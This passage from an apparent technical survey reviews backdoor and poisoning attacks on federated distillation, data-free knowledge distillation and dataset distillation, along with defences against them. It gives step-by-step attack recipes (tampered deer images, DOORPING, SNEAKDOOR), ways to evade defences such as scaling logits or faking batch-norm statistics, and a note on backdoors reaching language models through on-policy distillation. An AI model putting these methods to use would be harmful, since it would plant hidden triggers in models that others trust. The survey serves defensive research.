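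ExpGuard could easily miss a backdoor, because a client that gave false answers for only 100 of the 90,000 images would hardly raise its total score. Label skew can also cause false alarms, since an honest client with unusual data may get a high score. Roux and colleagues avoided this second problem by giving all clients similar data.

### Scrambled and enlarged logits

Other attacks rearrange the logits or scores that clients send. In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients give their top class the lowest score and move every other class up one place. If a picture of a cat scores 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", the malicious client reports 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 instead, so the false answer looks like a plausible mistake.

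Tang and colleagues tested the ranking attack over 200 rounds with 50 clients, whose predictions came from their own private images instead of a shared set. With 30% of clients malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.5% to 39.6% in one of their two systems, and sending random numbers reduced it to 40.7%. On photographs of house numbers, sending only zeros reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 55.4%, while the ranking attack reduced it to 58.2%. The results suggest that much of the damage comes from losing useful predictions, whatever the attackers send instead.

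In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) tested a more elaborate attack with a shared public dataset. They point out that logits show both which class the model prefers and which classes resemble each other. Reversing the signs removes only part of this information. If classes A, B, C and D have logits of 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, the reversed logits still show that A resembles B and that C resembles D.

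The attacker first trains a classifier on the public data and averages its logits for each class. It then divides each average vector's entries into high, middle and low groups and tries 500 random swaps between them, keeping those that mix the groups more thoroughly. Finally, it gives the highest value to the least likely class and multiplies all the logits by a constant greater than one.

The experiments used handwritten digits and ran for ten rounds. When 30% of clients were malicious, the attack substantially reduced accuracy in all three systems tested. DS-FL, which sharpens the averaged predictions, lost less accuracy when only 10% or 20% were malicious. FedDF was the most resistant. It is also the closest of the three to one-shot learning, because its clients upload models and the server computes the predictions.

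According to Yu and colleagues, FedDF is resistant because it performs distillation on the server and uses the softmax function. However, the softmax offers limited protection because FedDF applies it after averaging the logits, so a client can still distort the average with very large logits.

Yu and colleagues also designed a defence that uses only the current round, so a one-shot server could apply it unchanged. For each class, the server averages each client's logits, groups clients with similar averages and assumes that the largest group is honest. It then gives more weight to clients whose logits point in a similar direction to that group's average. In all three systems, with 30% of clients malicious, the defence brought accuracy close to its level without an attack.

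The weighting depends only on the direction of a client's logits, so a client can still enlarge them without losing weight. At the standard softmax temperature of 1, a client whose logits point in exactly the right direction gets about 7.4 times the weight of one whose logits point in exactly the wrong direction. The second client can cancel this difference by multiplying its logits by 7.4. A lower temperature raises the multiple it needs, and converting each client's logits to probabilities before averaging removes the problem. Under label skew, the largest group for a rare class may also consist of honest clients that have never seen that class.

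*SVAFD* (2025) tested another defence in four forms of federated distillation, against eight attacks on data, models and logits. On the house-number photographs, attack success rates fell gradually during training, and most ended below 20%. Training took many rounds, so these results don't show how well the defence would work with a single round.

### FD-DBA: a backdoor carried by false predictions

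*Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026) introduces FD-DBA, an attack that uses manipulated logits to plant a backdoor in the shared model. The attacker first distils the backdoor into its own model, imitating how knowledge will later pass to the shared model, and then attacks with distributed, optimised triggers. The paper reports high attack success rates without loss of clean accuracy, whether or not clients have similar data or the same model architecture. It also reports that the attack withstands robust aggregation.

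Optimised triggers may explain how such an attack overcomes the difficulty with the white square. Dao and colleagues' tests showed that such patterns can push models towards the target class before any poisoning. The model then has less to learn from the false predictions.

FD-DBA targets federated distillation, which normally repeats the exchange over many rounds. An attacker with a single upload could still test the transfer on its own model, especially if the distillation set is public. But it would have to optimise the trigger without seeing the shared model, and it could not correct a failed attempt.

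The paper calls FD-DBA the first backdoor attack designed for federated distillation, but Li and colleagues had already planted a backdoor in such a system through their compromised public dataset. Each round of distillation reinforced the backdoor, because honest clients trained on that data also gave the attacker's answer when the trigger appeared. If clients uploaded only once, later rounds would not reinforce the backdoor, but the clients would still have trained on the compromised data.

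### A clean teacher and tampered images

Tampered images can also plant a backdoor in a student model whose teacher was trained without poisoned data. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one clean teacher and one student. Other attacks start with a poisoned teacher and can work even when the student is trained on generated or unrelated images.

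A simple poisoned image works poorly against a clean teacher. If the attacker adds a white square to an image of a deer and labels it "frog", the teacher still predicts "deer". In tests on CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded nearly every time when the student learned only from the labels, but almost never when the student learned only from the teacher's predictions.

Ma and colleagues therefore made images that the teacher itself got wrong:

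1. Start with a picture of a deer and change its pixels slightly until the teacher classifies it as a frog.
2. Add a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner.
3. Check that the teacher still predicts "frog". If it doesn't, go back to the first step.
4. Add the image to the distillation set with the label "frog".

In the student's training data, the white square then appears only on images that the teacher labels as frogs. The researchers measure the attack success rate by adding only the square to deer images from the test set. The table compares several ways of making the other changes. The last column matters most for a public dataset without labels.

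| How the attacker changed the images | Success with labels and teacher weighted equally | Success with teacher only |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned images | 4% | 3% |
| PGD (many small gradient steps) | 99% | 99% |
| OnePixel (a very sparse change) | 82% | 56% |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 68% | 24% |
| CW (an almost invisible change) | 13% | 6% |

PGD did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 81% with the teacher only, compared with 77% for a student trained on clean images. The attack also worked on students with about a quarter as many parameters as the largest one tested.

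Ma and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to what the student learns to recognise. During training, the student sees the altered pixels and the white square together, but only the square appears in the test. If the altered pixels are easier to learn, as may have been the case with CW, the student can rely on them and ignore the square.

In the main tests, the researchers tampered with a copy of every deer image. In a separate test, they replaced only a tenth of the deer images, or about 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. However, they measured success only on deer, whereas the usual attack success rate covers every class except the target. Their results don't show whether the white square would also make the model classify a lorry as a frog.

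Tests on larger photographs are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that still looked like Chihuahuas but that the teacher classified as Egyptian cats, then added the white square. They report success rates of 90% to 98% on ordinary Chihuahua photographs with the square. But in a test that varied the balance between labels and teacher, adding only the square to such photographs succeeded 2% to 19% of the time, and the rates above 90% came from the manipulated images. They conclude from that test that the square alone "generalizes only weakly", which is difficult to reconcile with their main result.

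None of these experiments involved federated learning, but the student learned once from a fixed teacher, much as it would on a one-shot server. In that respect, these experiments are closer to one-shot federated learning than the attacks on federated distillation are.

Robust ways of combining clients' predictions offer little protection against this attack if most client models misclassify the tampered images. When 18 of 20 honest models classify a deer as a frog, voting, trimming and the geometric median all preserve the mistake. ExpGuard would treat the two correct models as outliers.

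But fooling most of the models is harder in one-shot federated learning. Ma and colleagues let the attacker check every image against the teacher, and PGD also uses the teacher's gradients. Here, the teacher is an ensemble that doesn't exist until the clients upload their models. An attacker who poisons a public dataset beforehand would have to prepare the images on a substitute model and hope they also fool the clients' models. The experiments did not test this.

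Ma and colleagues suggest three defences but leave them for future work. The server could reject images whose predicted class changes after a small transformation, look for similar images that the teacher repeatedly assigns to an unrelated class, or search the dataset for a repeated trigger pattern. A one-shot server could run all three checks before training the student. It could also compare the client models' predictions and remove images on which the models disagree sharply, although under label skew this would also remove genuine images of rare classes.

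## Distillation on generated data: how a backdoor survives without its trigger

A backdoor can survive distillation on generated data even when nobody adds its trigger to the images. In DENSE and Co-Boosting, the server generates the images itself, so an attacker has no shared dataset to tamper with. The server's operator doesn't know the trigger and so doesn't add it to the images. The student should therefore never be trained on a backdoored model's responses to the trigger, and would not be expected to learn the backdoor.

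Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, found that a backdoor often survives distillation on generated data. They used a single poisoned teacher and did not test federated learning, but they name malicious clients as one possible source of such a teacher.

### Ten backdoors, four ways of distilling

The researchers trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor. Every teacher was a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, with 16 layers. In each case, 10% of the training images were poisoned. They then distilled each teacher into a student half as wide, using four kinds of images:

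- Clean distillation used 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images.
- ZSKT, short for zero-shot knowledge transfer, trains a generator alongside the student to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree.
- CMI, short for contrastive model inversion, also uses disagreement, but adds losses that make the images more varied and realistic.
- Unrelated-image distillation used 10,000 patches cut from one large picture and mixed with one another.

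Distillation on clean data passed on none of the ten backdoors. Each of the three data-free methods passed on three to eight of them with attack success rates above 90%. The table gives the rates for ZSKT, which passed on three at that level.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, ZSKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in the corner (BadNets) | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Trojan square, 3 by 3 pixels | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% |
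| Trojan watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Blended picture | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| Trojan square, 8 by 8 pixels | 99.6% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Square in the corner (BadNets) | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Clean-label attack | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| Invisible change (L0) | 99.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Invisible change (L2) | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint signal across the image (Sig) | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |

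Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread across the whole image fail to transfer. Sig fits this explanation, but the watermark, which they also call a distributed trigger, transferred easily.

The results also depend on the dataset and the teacher. On photographs of traffic signs, ZSKT transferred every tested backdoor to the student. On CIFAR-10, the grid's success rate fell from 96.9% to 4.6% when a 40-layer teacher replaced the 16-layer one. A backdoor that failed in one of these tests could therefore succeed with another network or dataset.

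### How a generator can recreate a trigger

Hong and colleagues propose two causes. The first concerns methods that generate images, such as ZSKT. Let $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the teacher's and student's probability vectors for an image $x$, and let $\delta$ be the trigger. At first the student has no backdoor, so adding the trigger doesn't change its answer, and $S(x+\delta) = S(x)$. The disagreement on a triggered image is then

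$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

The equality holds because the trigger does not change the student's output. The inequality holds when the student has roughly learned the correct output for $x$, because the trigger moves the teacher's output away from the correct one.

Suppose that on a picture of a dog the teacher gives "dog", "cat" and "ship" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the student gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The disagreement is about 0.04. When the trigger is added to the picture, the teacher gives 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, while the student's probabilities stay the same. The disagreement rises to about 2.2, which is about 60 times as high.

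The generator's training increases this disagreement, which can push the generated images towards the trigger. The student then trains on those images and copies the teacher's answer, "cat". Once it does, the disagreement vanishes and the generator moves on to other patterns, but the student has already learned the backdoor.

This argument shows only that a generator could find the trigger. Many other patterns also make the teacher and student disagree, and Hong and colleagues conclude only that the chance of producing something close to the trigger is above zero. To look for direct evidence, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's logits on triggered images from its logits on clean ones, then applied it to the distillation images. They found no clear pattern for ZSKT and CMI and left the explanation to future work.

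Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*. They trained teachers to respond as differently as possible to two sets of images, which produces a strong backdoor when the second set consists of triggered images. Images that CMI generated from these teachers visibly mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 content with traces of the Sig or blended trigger.

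They attribute this partly to the batch-normalisation loss, which makes generated images match the statistics stored in the teacher. Half of each training batch came from the second set, so those statistics describe a mixture of the two. They tested this with a teacher that assigned all pictures of digits to one chosen class. A student distilled by the NAYER method put 97.9% of digits in that class with the loss and 8.0% without it. For CMI, removing the loss lowered the figure from 76.1% to 14.7%.

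However, removing the loss lowered the NAYER student's accuracy on ordinary images from 49.4% to 39.1%, though CMI's accuracy rose slightly. An ordinary backdoor would also change the statistics less, since attackers usually poison far less than half of the training data.

### What the teacher's predictions carry

The second cause explains how a backdoor can pass through unrelated patches, which were not adjusted to increase disagreement. In Hong and colleagues' tests with such patches, the watermark trigger still reached a 100% success rate and the grid trigger reached 99.6%, so the teacher's predictions on the patches must have carried the backdoor.

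A clear photograph of a dog contains strong evidence for one class, so weak activity in the part of the network that detects the trigger barely affects the output. That activity can matter more for a patch of sky or brickwork, which may contain little evidence for any class. For example, a texture slightly resembling the trigger might raise the teacher's probability for the target class, "cat", from 0.1 to 0.3. The teacher's full probability vector reflects this change even if "cat" isn't the top class. By copying thousands of such vectors, the student can learn which patterns raise the probability of "cat", and a complete trigger may then raise it much further.

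The logit classifier's results support this explanation. It flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark as for the L0 invisible trigger, which never transferred. Hong and colleagues suggest that the watermark resembles random noise, so some mixed patches come close to it by chance.

This cause also matters for one-shot servers that distil on public datasets. If the public images differ greatly from the clients' data, the server's situation is closer to the patch experiment than to the clean one, even if nobody has tampered with the images.

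In on-policy distillation, the student writes responses and the teacher supplies probabilities for them. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that language models trained this way also inherited backdoors after very little exposure to the trigger, even when harmful responses were removed from the training material. The paper concludes that the teacher's probabilities carried the backdoor. Unlike the image students, these models were sometimes exposed to the actual trigger.

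### When clean images also carry a backdoor

Whether clean distillation was safe in these tests depended on the trigger. An attacker who expects distillation can choose a pattern that clean images already contain. *INK* (2023) presents such an attack and calls the backdoored teacher a "poisoned labeler" because it attaches the attacker's labels to the student's data. The paper reports that the student's attack success rate was similar to the teacher's or higher.

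Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, automated the choice of pattern and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One version works as follows:

1. Take the same small patch, such as the bottom right corner, from thousands of clean images.
2. Find a patch that closely resembles many of the others.
3. Change the labels of the 5% of training images whose corners are most like it, leaving the pixels alone.
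4. After training, paste the patch onto any image to activate the backdoor.

A second version uses broad patterns of light and dark instead of a corner patch. After distillation on clean images, the two versions still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, while the success rates of four conventional triggers fell from at least 96% in the teacher to 1% or less in the student. The corner version lowered the teacher's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 73.1%, and the second version to 74.6%.

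The backdoor also survived distillation on a different photograph collection and on computer-generated scenes, although the students trained on those scenes were only about 15% accurate. It failed completely when the distillation set contained no images of the target class. This wouldn't protect DENSE, because its generator draws labels from every class.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) applies the same principle to language models by choosing triggers from the data that the attacker expects the student's trainer to use. In one-shot federated learning, an attacker could do this most easily if the server distils on a known public dataset.

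### Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD

Hong and colleagues also designed a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, with one part for each cause. The first part looks for generated images that activate a backdoor. Each channel in the later layers of an image network responds to a different feature. An ordinary prediction depends on many of these channels, while a backdoor often depends strongly on only a few. If the server randomly reorders the channels in the last few layers, the network usually can no longer recognise dogs but may still react to the trigger.

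Let $\tilde T$ be the shuffled teacher. The suspicion score for an image is

$$s(x) = \log \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means that shuffling hardly changed the prediction, which suggests that a trigger caused the prediction. In one test, a randomly chosen triggered image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time.

For ZSKT and CMI, the server adds a term to the generator's objective:

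$$\max_G\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\varphi(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,\tilde T(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is 1 if the original and shuffled teachers predict the same class and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the defence. When the predictions match, the extra term pushes the generator to change the image so that the teachers' outputs differ more. The server uses three shuffled copies of the teacher to reduce the effect of chance.

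With unrelated patches, the server has no generator to adjust, so it reduces the weight of suspicious images in the student's loss:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Big(1-\varphi(x)+\frac{\varphi(x)}{\alpha}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\Big]$$

If $\alpha$ were 10, a suspicious patch would count one tenth as much as one that isn't suspicious. Hong and colleagues preferred this to deleting patches because a smaller set could lead to overfitting.

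Some random shuffles fail to expose the backdoor. The server therefore first runs ordinary data-free distillation, saves some of the images and scores them with each shuffled teacher. It accepts a shuffle only if more than 2% of the scores lie over three standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 0.1% in a normal distribution. About 22% of shuffles passed in the researchers' tests. At that rate, the server would find a suitable shuffle within the eight allowed attempts about 86% of the time.

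The second part of the defence has the student correct itself late in training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

The inner step finds one small pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's predictions as much as possible across a batch of images. This pattern is a guess at the trigger, made without access to it. The outer step adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce the pattern's effect. The server combines this with ordinary distillation so that the student keeps learning the main task.

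The table shows results for triggers that had transferred.

| Distillation method | Trigger | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| ZSKT | Grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| CMI | Watermark | 99.0% | 8.0% | 89.1% | 79.8% |
| CMI | Square | 95.9% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 83.2% |
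| Unrelated patches | Watermark | 100% | 21.8% | 82.3% | 62.3% |
| Unrelated patches | Grid | 99.6% | 14.5% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

The two parts work best together. In a test on the watermark without any selection of shuffles, shuffling alone reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 57.0%, self-correction alone reduced it to 44.1%, and both reduced it to 22.5%. Against the grid, self-correction lowered the success rate only from 87.8% to 76.2%. Hong and colleagues explain that the grid was not the pattern that affected the student most, so the inner step tended to find a different one.

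Across all ten triggers with ZSKT, the defence kept the attack success rate at or below 33.3% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 11.3 percentage points. The largest loss came with the L2 invisible trigger, which hadn't transferred even without the defence. A server that doesn't know whether a teacher is poisoned would have to accept such losses as a precaution.

Choosing which parts to use is also harder in practice. Hong and colleagues drop the shuffling step if it reduces clean accuracy too much, and they consider accuracy when deciding whether to add self-correction. Measuring that accuracy requires real labelled images, which a data-free server doesn't have.

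### A stronger backdoor and newer defences

This defence fails against the teachers that Hong, Chen and colleagues trained to respond very differently to triggered and clean images. With CMI, the defence lowered the blended trigger's success rate only from 99.9% to 98.1%, while reducing clean accuracy from 50.5% to 16.4%. The Sig trigger, which had not transferred in the earlier ZSKT experiment, worked 100% of the time with or without the defence. The two studies used different networks and distillation methods, so the new training method may not be the only reason for Sig's success.

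In four of the 12 new undefended tests, the student's accuracy was 10% and the attack success rate was 100%, which means that the student assigned every image to the target class. These backdoors aren't useful, because anyone who tested the student on a few real images would notice the problem.

Their own defence, ATEsc, uses the fact that small changes easily alter such a teacher's predictions on ordinary images but rarely on triggered ones. The server perturbs every generated image in the direction most likely to change the teacher's prediction. If the prediction changes, the student learns from the image as usual. Otherwise, the server treats the image as suspicious and trains the student to give a different prediction from the teacher's.

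With CMI, ATEsc reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 19.0% and the Sig trigger's to 32.2%, without lowering accuracy. It was less reliable with NAYER, where the square trigger's success rate averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. The defence probably failed completely in some of those runs.

Other defences change the distillation itself. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) proposes masking suspicious features in the teacher. It reports that, against two attacks designed to survive distillation, this reduces the backdoor by 80% to 90% compared with ordinary feature distillation.

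Data-free distillation can even help to remove backdoors, and *DHBE* (2023) uses a restricted form of it to do so. *A New Data-Free Backdoor Removal Method via Adversarial Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains one generator to make clean images and another to make poisoned ones, and shuffles channels while distilling the model into a corrected copy. The paper reports good results against five attacks on two datasets.

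### From one poisoned teacher to an ensemble

A one-shot server distils an ensemble in which most members are probably honest. Hong and colleagues leave ensembles of teachers in federated learning to future work, citing DENSE as an example. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a client model and measured it after distillation with DENSE or Co-Boosting. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* has a similar setting, but it studies unreliable clients that make the shared model less fair. What happens to a backdoor in such an ensemble therefore has to be inferred from the methods' loss functions.

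Honest clients weaken the first step of the generator argument. In the earlier ensemble of ten, nine honest models each give "dog" a logit 4 higher than "cat". Suppose the student has learned the same gap and these are the only two classes. If the backdoored model were the only teacher and gave "cat" a logit 10 higher than "dog" on a triggered image, its disagreement with the student, measured by the KL divergence, would be about 4.0. In the ensemble, it only reduces the average lead for "dog" from 4 to 2.6, so the disagreement is about 0.04, over 90 times smaller.

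In DENSE, this disagreement would not lower the generator's loss, because the loss counts only images that the ensemble and the student classify differently. The attacker can overcome this by training its model to give "cat" a logit lead of 50 on triggered images. "Cat" then leads by 1.4 in the averaged logits, so the image counts and the disagreement rises to about 2.7. If the server averaged probabilities instead of logits, the average probability of "cat" would be only 0.12, however large the attacker's logits were.

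Dilution also limits how much of the backdoor a student can learn by accurately copying the ensemble. If the ensemble still classifies an image of a dog with the trigger as a dog, a perfect copy will do the same. The single-teacher experiments could not show this effect because their teachers predicted the attacker's target class for nearly every triggered image.

### Why the generator may favour the attacker

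Honest models agree most on clear pictures, but a generator doesn't have to produce them. Suppose that on strange images, each of nine honest models independently favours "dog" or "cat" at random, and the gap between its two scores has a standard deviation of 2. Their combined gap then has a standard deviation of 6, so adding a backdoored model that favours "cat" by 10 would put "cat" ahead about 95% of the time. Real models often make similar mistakes, which would make the honest total larger and reduce the attacker's influence. Even so, DENSE's disagreement loss favours images near decision boundaries, where the honest models' lead is small and one client can change the result.

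DENSE's classification loss rewards images that the ensemble assigns to their randomly drawn labels, which gives a backdoor a way to survive distillation that ZSKT lacks. With ten classes, about 13 images in each batch of 128 would have the label "cat". The generator can satisfy the loss by producing either features that honest models associate with cats or a trigger-like pattern that makes the backdoored model's logit for "cat" very large. In the second case, the pattern would appear mostly on images that the ensemble labels "cat". Ma and colleagues deliberately created the same association to plant their backdoor.

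The batch-normalisation loss could also help, and the attacker has unusual control over it. For an input $u$, such a layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. An attacker can replace $\mu$ with any other value $\mu'$ and add $\gamma(\mu'-\mu)/\sigma$ to $\beta$. The layer's output stays exactly the same, so the model makes the same predictions, but the server now steers its generator towards false statistics. The attacker could choose those of triggered images.

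Honest clients' statistics would counteract this only if the trigger noticeably changed the features in their networks, and a small trigger might not. This assumes the server compares the images with each client's statistics inside that client's own network.

Learned client weights could amplify the effect. In Co-Boosting, Dai and colleagues' method, trigger-like images labelled "cat" would raise the backdoored client's weight. The client would then have more influence over the generator, which might produce more such images. With ten clients and steps of 0.01, ten increases in a row would raise the client's weight from 0.1 to 0.2, before normalisation.

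Two features of Co-Boosting work against this loop. The server gives less weight to images that are easy for the ensemble, and an effective trigger makes an image easy. The backdoored client must also do well on images of the other classes, or those images will lower its weight in the ensemble.

### Applying the defences to an ensemble

The student's self-correction should carry over most easily, because it needs only the student and a set of images. For the shuffling defence, the server could either shuffle all the client models and compare the ensemble's answers, or score each client separately. Separate scores might reveal which client is responsible for a suspicious image, whereas the original defence involved only one teacher. With ten clients and three shuffled copies of each, the server would have to run 30 extra models on every batch.

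Label skew could cause false alarms. An honest client trained on only two classes may keep the same answer after shuffling about half the time by chance. Reducing the weight of every image that triggers an alarm could remove much of what the student needs to learn about rare classes. The server would need to compare scores among clients with similar mixes of classes, but in DENSE it receives only their models and doesn't know those mixes.

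## Uploaded data, borrowed models and a dishonest server

A backdoor can also reach the shared model without passing through a client's classifier. In FedSD2C, for example, clients upload a distilled version of their data, and the server trains directly on it. A malicious client therefore chooses some of the training examples itself and has no honest models to outvote.

### Building a trigger into a distilled dataset

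Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few artificial images, which are still enough to train a fairly accurate model. It differs from knowledge distillation, which trains one model to copy another. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which 100 artificial images replace the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A model trained on the 100 images reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the full set.

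An attacker could draw a trigger on the finished images. When Liu and colleagues did this to one image in 100, the attack success rate was only 15.2%. Marking many more would risk detection, because a person can quickly look through 100 images.

NAIVEATTACK poisons the data before distillation. It puts a white square of 2 by 2 pixels on 1% of the original images, changes their labels to the target class and runs the distillation as usual. The square becomes hard to see in the distilled images, but the backdoor often disappears too. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 10.5% to 69.2%, depending on the distillation algorithm and the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2023) also warns that distillation can weaken a badly designed trigger.

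A second attack, DOORPING, keeps changing the trigger so that it survives:

1. Train a network on the current distilled images.
2. In the layer before the output, select the neuron with the largest total weights. Adjust the trigger's four pixels to make that neuron respond more strongly, aiming for ten times its current output.
3. Put the new trigger on 1% of the original images and give them the target label.
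4. Update the distilled images to match the partly poisoned originals.
5. Repeat for several hundred epochs.

With ten distilled images per class, DOORPING succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, with both distillation algorithms and both networks. In one of these tests, clean accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 64.9% without an attack. The lowest success rate on any of the four main datasets was 69.3%, on photographs of house numbers.

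These experiments model a company that distils a whole dataset for a customer, whereas a client in federated learning holds only part of the data. When Liu and colleagues distilled only 20% of the original images, most attack success rates were much lower, and one was 23.5%. Extreme compression can also remove the backdoor. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, DOORPING's success rate was 23% to 27% under one of the two distillation algorithms, but clean accuracy was also only 23%. The other algorithm fully preserved the backdoor.

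Liu and colleagues wrote that their attack could not run in federated learning, because distilled datasets from different clients were impractical to combine. Newer methods do combine such data. In *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025), all clients work on one shared set of artificial images, and the server averages their changes over many rounds. The researchers tested DOORPING with attackers controlling just under half of the clients. The attack remained effective with three clients but generally weakened as the number of clients rose to ten, especially on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

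Averaging may let honest clients remove the trigger from every image, but a one-shot server that pools the uploads leaves the malicious images intact. If ten clients each send 100 images, one attacker supplies a tenth of the training set. Training on the honest images doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger, because none of them contains it. But Liu and colleagues trained their victims' models only on the attacker's images, so the attack could succeed less often with a mixed pool.

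### Triggers that are harder to see

Later attacks are designed to hide the trigger better or make it more durable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* proposes two triggers based on a mathematical analysis of what survives distillation. One relies on size, since larger triggers carry over better from distilled images to real ones. The other, relax-trigger, also reduces the conflict between what a model learns from clean and poisoned images. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that relax-trigger was the more robust of the two against eight defences.

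*SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed pattern with a faint change computed for each image. The attacker distils the clean data, trains a model on the result and finds the two classes that the model most often confuses. If the model often mistakes cats for dogs, the attacker trains a generator to make small changes to cat pictures so that the model classifies them as dogs. The attacker then adds the altered cats to the "dog" class and distils that class again. The distillation method matches the average features of the artificial images to those of the originals, so the new "dog" images take on some features of the altered cats.

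With 50 distilled images per class, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time across five datasets and four distillation methods. It was less reliable when the victim trained a different kind of network from the attacker's. Success rates fell below 90% in six of 27 such tests, with a low of 54%, even leaving out one distillation method that preserved information poorly. The generator learns to alter images of only one class, so these figures may not be comparable with success rates measured over all classes. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack needs a fairly large share of poisoned data. *InkDrop* (2026) uses a similar approach but starts with images already near the boundary, and reports success rates of 93% to 100%.

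An attacker may not need the original data. In *Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker intercepts a clean distilled dataset on its way to the user and trains a model on it. The attacker then adjusts random noise until the model confidently classifies it as each class, producing rough stand-ins for the missing real images. The attacker adds a trigger to these stand-ins and uses them to alter the distilled dataset, while keeping its effect on ordinary training almost unchanged. In some cases the attack took less than a minute. In federated learning, digital signatures on the uploads would expose tampering in transit, but not a client that poisoned its own data.

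### What the server can check in uploaded data

The server can look at the images, but distilled images often look strange even when they are clean. Liu and colleagues therefore tried three statistical checks on datasets poisoned by DOORPING:

- SCAn looks for a class that seems to contain two different groups of images. It never flagged the target class in the reported results.
- Spectral Signatures gives each image an outlier score. In 11 of 16 tests, the poisoned images looked less suspicious on average than the clean ones.
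- SPECTRE is a more robust version of the outlier test. Its accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% on equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, where guessing would give 50%. It was perfect only on the house numbers, with one of the two distillation algorithms.

Checks on the trained model did no better. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that forces one class, missed DOORPING in every reported test, and Yang and colleagues found that it missed their attack too. Two defences weakened SNEAKDOOR but usually ruined the model. In one CIFAR-10 test, a defence called PDB lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 14%, but clean accuracy also fell from 63% to 14%. The best result was on another dataset, where PDB lowered the success rate from 97% to 4% and clean accuracy from 60% to 47%.

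Unlike the customer in these studies, a one-shot server receives data from several clients, so it could train a model on all the uploads except one and check the model's predictions against the labels in the remaining upload. Images labelled "dog" that carry features of cats might then stand out. Under label skew, an honest client with the only pictures of a rare class would also stand out. The server could also limit how many images it takes from each client to cap an attacker's share of the training set.

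### Decoders and embeddings

FedCVAE clients upload decoders, which turn a random code and a class label into an image. Attacks through uploaded decoders seem to have received little attention, but the method's design appears to allow an easy one. A malicious client could train its decoder so that, when the server requests a cat, it sometimes generates a dog with a white square added to the image. The server itself would then label that image "cat". The attacker could also exaggerate the share of cats in the class proportions it reports, so that the server requests more of these images.

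A decoder lets the server generate any number of images. If 1% of the "cat" codes produce a poisoned image, 500 random "cat" codes have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. The server would still have to recognise the poisoned image, perhaps by checking whether other clients' decoders produce anything similar for the same class.

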